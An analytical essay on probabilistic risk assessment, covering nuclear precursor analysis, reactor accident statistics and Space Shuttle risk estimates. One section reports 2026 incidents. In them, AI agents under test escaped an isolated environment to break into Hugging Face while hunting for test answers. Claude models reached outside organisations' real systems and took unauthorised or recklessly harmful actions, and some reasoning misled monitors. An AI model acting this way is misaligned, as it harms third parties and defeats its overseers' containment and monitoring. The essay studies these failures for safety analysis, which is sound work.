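When a safeguard is broken for a while but no disturbance happens, the analyst calculates how much the risk of core damage rose during that time. If one of the invented plant's two safeguards were broken for three months, the increase would be about 0.25 years × 0.1 disturbances a year × 1/100, or one in 4,000.

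According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the failed equipment or used something else in its place. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC finalises a precursor analysis.

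Few reported events are classified as precursors. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports in 2024. The initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor, for which the operator had filed no event report.

### From single events to a frequency

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, add up the scores and divide by the operating time:

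core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

Each p is the conditional probability for one precursor. The operating record shows how often accident sequences began, so analysts don't have to estimate that frequency.

Suppose 50 of the invented plants run for 20 years, or 1,000 reactor-years in total. They should have about 100 disturbances. In one of these, on average, the first safeguard fails and the second prevents an accident. That near miss scores 1/100, and dividing by 1,000 gives one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the same as the event tree. Near misses of this kind are a hundred times more common than accidents, so the record contains some evidence long before the first accident.

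An analyst can easily count the same risk twice. The other 99 disturbances could also have led to accidents, so the analyst might give each of them the model's usual score of 1/10,000. These scores add up to 0.0099, which nearly doubles the total and gives one accident in about 50,000 years. This is an error because the sum now includes the first safeguard's failure both as an event that happened once and as a possibility in each of the other 99 disturbances.

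The NRC's threshold for disturbances excludes routine shutdowns, which avoids this error. Maintenance creates a similar problem. The models already include the average time equipment spends under repair, so an analyst who sets a pump to "under repair" has to avoid counting that time again.

Actual accidents are also hard to score. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because core damage occurred. Wheatley and colleagues argue that this overcounts, since a stuck valve that contributed to the accident could have closed. A method that scores near misses by how they might have become worse should also consider how accidents might have been less severe.

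### What the NRC found

The programme's first report covered 1969 to 1979. Its analysts read about 19,400 event reports and identified 169 precursors. The NRC's current list of significant precursors includes these four events:

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975: fire in the control and power cables | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: instrument failure and loss of the main water supply | 0.3 |
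| Davis-Besse, 1977: relief valve stuck open | 0.001 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damage to the reactor vessel's lid, with other faults | 0.006 |

The Browns Ferry fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks around cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators kept the fuel cool with pumps meant for other purposes. The NRC calculated a 40% chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

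More than two dozen other events from the 1970s scored higher than the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, in which a valve stuck open. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the fuel melted. An event with a modest score can still reveal a weakness that matters at another plant.

Sattison reports that the precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied a core damage frequency of about 23 per 10,000 reactor-years, while those from 1980 and 1981 implied 1.6, about a fourteenth as high. The analysts used the same selection criteria for both periods. They attributed the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer connections between failures.

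Part of the fall could also be luck. The scores for Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco add up to 0.7, while the other 31 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.26. Any two-year period without an event like the Browns Ferry fire would look much safer than the 1970s. Similarly, two of the 74 precursors Hunter counts from 2015 to 2024, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The 74 events therefore provide much less statistical evidence about the total than 74 events of similar risk would.

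Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its models and its criteria for selecting events. Wheatley and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the American core damage frequency fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and they find that its recent level supports PRA estimates below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. They acknowledge that their result assumes the underlying precursor analysis is complete and representative.

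### How much the scores depend on the model

That agreement is weaker evidence for PRA than it looks, because the scores come from PRA models. If the invented plant's safeguards are independent, the near miss above scores 1%. If they share a battery, it scores about 11%, since the first safeguard may have failed because the battery is dead. The operating record is the same in both cases. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) allows the shared fraction of failures to range from 2% to 20%, which would give this event a score between 3% and 21%.

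Precursors can also expose errors in a model. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of American precursors from 2000 to 2010. An event that doesn't fit anywhere in the event trees is direct evidence that the list of accident sequences is incomplete. The 30% is a share of events, though, so it doesn't show how much of the risk was missing. The NRC uses such events to improve its models, for example in how they treat common-cause failures and repairs by the crew.

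Near misses also test the remaining safeguards. In the invented plants, ten events in which the first safeguard fails and the second works would be about as strong evidence against a shared battery as a thousand joint tests without a joint failure. The simple sum of scores leaves out this evidence because it treats equipment that worked as if nobody had observed it working.

Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, applied the same reasoning to real reactors. He split the probability of a melt into the chance of a precursor and the chance that the remaining safeguards then fail. He then updated the 1975 study's estimates with the number of precursors and the absence of a melt, which lowered the estimated melt probability by a factor of two to four. Engineers had not yet established that fuel had melted at Three Mile Island. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996),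 in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, developed a Bayesian method for estimating the yearly core damage frequency from precursors.

Operators and the NRC can also score the same fault differently. Suppose the NRC calculates that a broken pump raised the chance of core damage by 2 in 100,000, but the operator argues that its crew would have had a 90% chance of repairing the pump in time. If so, the increase was 2 in a million. On the scale the NRC uses for inspection findings, this would lower the fault from "substantial" to "low to moderate" significance, so the operator has a reason to argue for the lower number.

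The NRC's precursor programme can also count a failure when no one is at fault. After a backup generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC made a preliminary finding against the operator, then reviewed the operator's own evaluation and decided that there had been no performance deficiency. The programme's analysts scored the failure separately and counted it as a precursor at both of the plant's reactors.

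Ayoub and colleagues propose measuring all plants with "the same 'ruler'". They built one generic model for each of the two main types of light-water reactor. Each model has fewer than 250 basic failures, whereas a detailed PRA may have tens of thousands. The results agree well with published PRAs, and anyone can inspect the models. Using shared models is a good way to settle disputes between operators and regulators, though an error in a generic model would affect the scores of every plant it covers.

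### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI models had left a test environment it described as highly isolated and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test measured the models' hacking ability, so OpenAI had run it without some of the safeguards used in its released products. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity.

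This was an accident for Hugging Face, but at most a precursor to a catastrophe. OpenAI had assumed that the test environment would keep the models off the open internet. The models found a way out, so how well the environment isolated a model depended on that model's ability. An estimate based on successful containment of earlier models would therefore have been too favourable for these models.

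There had been warnings. In May, according to a later technical report from OpenAI, agents under test used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with each other. In early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. A precursor programme would look for events like these and assess what else had to fail before an agent reached the outside world. The report concludes that security controls need to be independent of one another, the same lesson reactor engineers drew from common-cause failures.

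OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

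The assumption that failed here was more basic than OpenAI's, because the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had strengthened monitoring elsewhere but overlooked tests, especially those run by other organisations. The same post mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. A test like that can't rely on isolation, so safety depends on the model's behaviour and on whoever is watching it.

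### Why these events have no agreed score

An analyst scoring such an event would need a defined accident, an event tree leading to it, and failure rates for the remaining safeguards. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of core damage, which is a physical condition that engineers can define. The analyst could define the accident as mass deaths from a cyberattack or as a permanent loss of human control, but each would need a different event tree.

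It is also unclear whether the 2026 incidents were partway to either outcome. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that its models had kept to their assigned tasks, with no sign that agents had coordinated or tried to evade oversight. To cause a catastrophe, the models would have had to do something different in kind, not just more of the same, and no operating record shows how likely that is.

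AI developers have an advantage over reactor engineers, who can't rerun the Browns Ferry fire to see how often it would end badly. Anthropic could restart its models from recorded points in their runs. One model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated test based on the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. These conditional probabilities come from repeated trials and are the kind a precursor analysis needs, but they cover only one step. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying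 the results to the real world.

The later steps have no such figures. Suppose a catastrophe required the 30% step and three more failures, each with a probability between 1% and 50%. The score could be anything from 3 in 10 million to nearly 4%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would also assume that the steps are independent, which Anthropic's tests of its monitors give reason to doubt. Some monitors would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied closely, but those that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had argued that its environment was simulated, and the same bad argument persuaded the monitor, so two safeguards failed for one reason, as two systems can when they share a dead battery.

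### Reporting rules and incident counts

A precursor programme also depends on people reporting what goes wrong. American law requires reactor operators to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began. The data still have gaps, because operators don't usually report the failure of only one of several redundant sets of equipment.

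Incident reporting rules are newer for AI than for reactors. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers of large frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

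Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law will miss a good deal. It selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, but the risk from an agent also depends on its tools, autonomy and where people use it. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't see what goes wrong afterwards. There are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting them. Matias and Zhang recommend reducing the burden of filing reports and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

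The 2026 incidents show how easily a count can be too low. When Anthropic gave its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may be the easiest to find.

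The cause of an incident can remain uncertain for weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reported a break-in by an AI agent system before it knew which model was responsible. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. It later found that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A database that recorded only the first accounts would list no developer for the Hugging Face break-in and an incomplete cause for Anthropic's incidents.

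Exposure, the number of runs in which an incident was possible, is the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or one in 23,500. With the fourth incident, the total is seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The smaller group is closer to the true exposure, but it left out the fourth incident. The larger group includes many transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened. Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same test and attacked the same target, so they are not independent. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where people aren't telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are active.

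The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures were also not independent, because Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement. If other developers search their own records, the number of reported incidents could rise even if the true rate is falling.

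## Reactor risk predictions compared with reactor accidents

Accidents can test a PRA more independently than near misses can, because identifying melted reactor fuel doesn't require a risk model. By the end of 2013, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, which is enough to refute some risk estimates but much too little to confirm the lowest ones.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

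The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one-in-200 chance each year of a core melt somewhere among the 100 reactors expected to be running by about 1980. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. Its executive summary said that an accident at one of those reactors that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many.

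Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain only that the error bands were too narrow. The study did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, which raised its estimate, but it also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed accident sequences, which would lower it. The group was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

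In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. Frank von Hippel, a member of his group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

The NRC accepted the group's findings on 18 January 1979 (Raju gives the year as 1978). It said it did not regard the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accident" as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

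The industry thought the Reactor Safety Study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, which would mean one melt in 240,000 reactor-years. It agreed that the study's error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

### Did the study foresee Three Mile Island?

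On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened and stuck open. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the cooling system and concluded that the reactor had too much water. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, they turned off a pump and drained more water, which left the system losing over 750 gallons a minute. Part of the fuel melted.

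The study had named routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and this accident involved all of them. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. A history published by the NRC says the accident, which destroyed the reactor, saved the study's report.

However, the study had not described this accident. A review published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS) points out that the plant's own safety analysis left out leaks from very small breaks, and that a stuck relief valve made the plant respond very differently from how it would respond to the small breaks the analysis covered. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room.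 The study had not included this in its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail.

Both readings are fair. The study was right about which risks needed attention, and a regulator who had acted on its ranking would have paid more attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. But its calculation left out a main cause of the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident doesn't show that its risk estimate was right.

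In a draft on the future of AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the stronger claim that the study predicted several details of the accident "before any nuclear accidents had occurred". A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400 was the study's report number), investigated the claim and concluded that the case had little relevance to whether we can know what to do about AI. The draft was also wrong that no accidents had occurred, since fuel had already melted at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969.

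### Raju's test of the vendors' claims

Reactor vendors now predict much lower accident rates than the 1975 study did. Areva claimed about seven core damage accidents in ten million reactor-years for its EPR design, and Westinghouse about five for its AP1000. Officials at India's nuclear power company claimed one in ten million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju compared these claims with eight core damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. The eight are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima, two partial melts at Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) and one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989).

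The test starts from a flat prior on a single accident rate λ for every reactor, so n accidents in T reactor-years give the posterior gamma(n + 1, T). The probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed rate λ₀ is the area under this curve from zero to λ₀. If λ₀T is small, this is approximately

P(λ ≤ λ₀) ≈ (λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

At the EPR's claimed rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide, λ₀T, is 0.0108. Raising this to the ninth power and dividing by 9! gives about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

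| Design | Claimed accidents per reactor-year | Probability that the rate is this low, counting Fukushima as three accidents | Counting Fukushima as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| AP1000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Kudankulam | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |

This rules out an average accident rate below one per million reactor-years for the reactors that have run. But the vendors made their claims about newer designs than the ones that failed, and no EPR or AP1000 had started operating by 2012. To refute the vendors, Raju also needs to show that new reactors can't be hundreds of times safer than old ones.

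Raju tries to do this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, by up to a factor of 50. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the probability for the EPR is about one in 100 billion. However, the observed rate on that count is about 550 times the EPR's claimed rate, so the limit of 50 rules out most of the improvement the vendor claims. Raju says readers can remove the limit. Removing it raises the probability to between 1% and 2%, although the accident rate would have to have fallen several thousandfold since the first reactors. A fall that large is hard to believe, but the reasons for doubting it have to come mostly from engineering.

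Testing a predicted accident rate directly requires operating data on the same design. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the batteries of its 787 airliner to give off smoke once in ten million flight hours, but they did so twice in 52,000 hours. If Boeing's rate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Even one accident in the first thousand reactor-years of EPR operation would be strong evidence against Areva's figure. Operating experience alone could support the figure only if EPRs ran for more than four million reactor-years without an accident.

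Raju also argues that the suppliers' behaviour shows they don't trust their own numbers. India capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor for the full amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, yet foreign suppliers resisted accepting even part of the liability. This is weaker evidence than the accident record, because a supplier might fear that a future government would ignore the cap. Some estimates put the damage from Fukushima at $200 billion, and a company could reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of a loss that would bankrupt it.

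### The NRC's reply

After Fukushima, several researchers divided the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the total reactor-years of operation and got rates well above PRA estimates. In 2013 George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, started the project that led to the report by Siu and colleagues. Siu and colleagues mainly object that this calculation treats all reactors as if they had the same design and conditions in every decade.

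PRA estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of 20. Owners have also changed their plants in response to accidents and to PRAs. The 1975 study warned readers not to multiply its figure by 1,000 reactors to get the risk in 2000, because later reactors would probably be safer.

The objection is sound for decisions about a single plant, because a world average can't show whether that plant needs a higher sea wall or another generator. NRC staff gave a similar answer when a member of the public argued that the risk analysis for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should use accident statistics.

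But plants don't have to be exchangeable for the total number of accidents to test a set of PRAs. If each plant has its own accident rate, the expected total is

λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λₙTₙ

where each λ is one plant's rate and each T is its years of operation. If accidents at different plants are independent, the total still follows a Poisson distribution. The difficulty is that nobody has a PRA estimate for every reactor in every period. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the accident record and PRA estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

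It is also unclear how much safer reactors have become. Risk studies from the mid-1990s implied about a 1% chance per year of a core damage accident somewhere in a fleet of 100 American reactors, while later estimates imply about 0.5%. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to better plants and partly to changes in the models.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, also studied smaller accidents. On one list, the yearly rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactors in 1963 to 4 in 2010. A shorter list showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years or so. The data are patchy. The United States had 54 recorded accidents, while the rate in other countries would suggest about 15, which could reflect either more accidents or better reporting. A fall by a factor of 2.5 is much smaller than the improvement the vendors' figures require, though meltdowns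 may not have declined at the same pace as smaller accidents.

### What counts as an accident

According to Raju, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive record of core damage accidents. Researchers therefore make their own lists, and the estimated accident rate depends on which accidents they include.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
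|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 16 |
| Power reactors, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| Raju's list | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
| Chapelcross in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 4 | 14,766 | 2.7 |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 2.6 |
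| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 2.0 |

The estimates that Siu and colleagues collected range from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The lowest is for American reactors at inland sites and also draws on precursor scores. The highest, in the first row of the table, is a poor guide to that group's risk because the group was chosen in response to the Fukushima accident. An analyst who selects a type of reactor because it has just failed will nearly always find a high rate.

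The lists differ in which accidents they include as well as in how they count Fukushima. Raju includes Saint-Laurent and Greifswald but not Chapelcross, while Rose and Sweeting include only Chapelcross of those three. Rose and Sweeting's four accidents give a rate of one melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% range from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

### The same rate in America and worldwide

Recent PRAs put the average core damage frequency of American reactors at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This equals the 1975 study's one in 20,000, but Siu and colleagues call the similarity largely a coincidence, since the study gave no figures for the core damage risk from earthquakes or from fires and floods inside the plant. One calculation can therefore test both estimates. Over 3,840 American reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is

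3,840 × 5/100,000 ≈ 0.19

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.19), or about 17%. Over the world's 15,182 reactor-years through 2013, the same rate predicts 0.76 accidents.

| Record | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.19 | 1 | 17% |
| World, three best-known accidents | 0.76 | 3 | 4% |
| World, counting Fukushima as three and including Fermi 1 | 0.76 | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
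| World, Raju's list | 0.76 | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |

One American accident is unsurprising at the PRA rate, but it isn't much evidence for that rate. If American reactors had the average rate that Rose and Sweeting found for the world, the chance of exactly one accident would be 37%, compared with 16% at the PRA rate. The accident is therefore a little over twice as likely at the higher rate, which is only weak evidence for it. The accident is stronger evidence against lower estimates. The chance of any accident would have been 0.4% at the rate of one in a million that officials had expected before 1975, and 1.6% at the industry's rate of one in 240,000.

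The result also depends on when we stop counting. Lewis and colleagues estimated that the largest American commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years by 1978. At a rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of an accident that early was only about 1.5%. But stopping right after an accident makes the rate look too high. If we stop in 2013 instead, most of the later reactor-years provide little evidence about the reactors the study analysed, because owners had changed their plants after Three Mile Island.

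If we accept the longer lists of accidents, the worldwide accident record is strong evidence against using the American average as a forecast for all reactors. It doesn't refute the American PRAs, which didn't cover Chernobyl or Saint-Laurent. The probabilities in the last two rows are too small because they treat the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that when the 1975 study appeared, the actual risk of a core melt was 4 to 10 times the study's estimate. The factor of four comes from three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the factor of ten from two in the first 4,000. Those 4,000 reactor-years end soon after Chernobyl, so the factor of ten is probably too high.

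They attribute the gap to "unknown and underappreciated risks", NASA's term for risks that a model omits or underestimates at the time. They think only Fukushima came from a known risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate, which would suggest that the study was about right for the dangers it included. But a single accident is consistent with a very wide range of rates, and deciding afterwards which dangers were known requires a lot of judgement. They acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

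National records without accidents are just as easy to overinterpret. In 2011 India's prime minister called the country's safety record over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". A country with Raju's world accident rate would have about an 80% chance of no accidents in 394 reactor-years, the total India later reached.

### Testing a range instead of a single rate

The calculations so far treat the PRA's prediction as a single rate, although analysts normally state a range. Martz and Picard (1998), in *On comparing PRA results with operating experience*, developed a consistency test that accounts for this uncertainty. They applied it to the high-pressure cooling systems of 11 American boiling-water reactors, using operating data that had not gone into the PRAs.

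The test measures how likely data at least as extreme as the actual record would be if the PRA were right. The analyst calculates this probability for each failure rate in the PRA's distribution, then averages the results, weighted by each rate's probability in that distribution. A very small average means that the PRA is hard to reconcile with the record.

Suppose a PRA estimates a cooling system's failure rate at one in 50 demands, and the system then fails four times in 60 demands. At the estimated rate, the chance of four or more failures is 3.2%, so the result would count as inconsistent with the PRA by the usual 5% standard. Now suppose the PRA had instead given equal odds to rates of one in 100 and three in 100. The average rate is still one in 50, but the chance of four or more failures is 0.3% at the lower rate and 10.6% at the higher one. The average of those two chances is 5.4%,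 just above the threshold, so the same result would not count as inconsistent.

A PRA is therefore easier to refute if the analyst understates its uncertainty, and it can pass almost any test if the range is wide enough. The 1975 study's factor-of-five uncertainty puts the upper end of its range at one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, close to Rose and Sweeting's worldwide figure of one in 3,700. But the range extends down to one in 100,000, so it would also have passed if the world had suffered one core melt or none. Agreement at the edge of such a wide range only weakly supports the central estimate.

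### What Fukushima showed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi. Analysts estimate that the fuel in Unit 1 was damaged after about four hours, in Unit 3 after 42 hours and in Unit 2 after 77 hours. Multiplying the three reactors' separate failure probabilities would not give the probability that all three fail, because the same tsunami hit them all. The same problem applies to the plant's backup generators.

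Raju counts three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total operating time, while Rose and Sweeting count one because the melts had a single cause. Counting three is right for calculating the average number of melts per reactor-year, but counting one is better for judging how much evidence the accident provides.

Suppose the world's reactors stand in groups of three, and each site has a disaster that melts all three cores once in 10,000 years on average. Each reactor's core damage frequency is then one in 10,000 per year, the same as it could be if the reactors melted independently. Both cases average 1.5 melts over 15,000 reactor-years, but their likely accident records are very different.

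| | No melts | Three or more melts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent melts | 22% | 19% |
| Melts in groups of three | 61% | 39% |

If reactors can fail together, a clean record is less reassuring and three meltdowns at once are less surprising. A probabilistic risk assessment that treats each reactor separately may give the right meltdown frequency for each one and still badly underestimate the chance of several melting down together. Emergency planners need to know that chance because crews and equipment may have to deal with several damaged reactors at once.

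Fukushima also supported the Lewis group's doubts about dismissing earthquakes and other hazards that can disable many safeguards at once. Recent American estimates include external hazards, but Siu and colleagues consider the methods for some of them, such as tsunamis, less mature than those for failures inside the plant. In its PRA for the AP1000, Westinghouse judged the core damage risk from external flooding, extreme winds and similar hazards small compared with the risk from other causes. External hazards matter a great deal for a claim of five accidents in ten million reactor-years. A flood that reached the plant once in 100,000 years and caused core damage one time in ten would by itself produce twice the claimed rate.

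Siu and colleagues warn against drawing too much from the details of one disaster. They ask what lessons people would have drawn if the tsunami had been just as high at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant but much lower at Daiichi.

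## Space Shuttle risk predictions compared with its flights

The Space Shuttle's record is simpler to compare with risk predictions than that of the world's reactors, because NASA flew one basic design and the numbers of flights and losses are undisputed. NASA launched 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles. Challenger broke up during the 25th launch, in January 1986, after a seal in a solid-fuel booster failed. Columbia broke up at the end of the 113th mission, in 2003. Before the first accident, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000 per flight.

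### Estimates made before Challenger

NASA's managers gave the lowest estimate of the Shuttle's risk, about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger.

NASA's early risk studies could hardly have corrected the managers' views. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that the agency told its analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. Using such inputs, the studies estimated a risk of one in several thousand for the whole Shuttle.

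One contractor examined the record of solid-fuel boosters and found a failure rate of about 1 in 40. Jones (2019) recounts in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that the study's sponsor at NASA disregarded this figure and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment". An Air Force review found no quantitative justification for those numbers and estimated a rate of about 1 in 100 from the boosters' record.

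Benjamin and colleagues show the same range, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, for an analysis by Wiggins. This is probably the study Jones describes, although they plot the range as the risk of losing the crew and Jones gives it as the risk of a booster failure. They also show an estimate of 1 in 35 by Weatherwax, based on experience with earlier solid rockets.

| Estimate per flight | Whose | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
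|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins, low end | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins, high end | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 3.9 | 90% |

The flights refute the managers' figure and make even 1 in 1,000 hard to believe. They don't establish whether the engineers' 1 in 100 or Weatherwax's 1 in 35 is more accurate, because exactly two losses are only about one and a half times as likely at the first rate as at the second.

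### Why other rockets were a better guide

Feynman relied on a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought careful inspection and selection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was twice the risk per booster.

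A count of rocket failures includes those that nobody foresaw, such as an explosion caused by a seal that no analyst had worried about. The managers based their number on neither a count nor a worked-out list of causes. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

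He also pointed out that a vehicle with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 should have flown almost without incident, whereas hot gas had eroded the booster seals on several flights. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and said this gave a safety factor of three, but the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some points were twice the predicted value. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have supported a much higher risk estimate.

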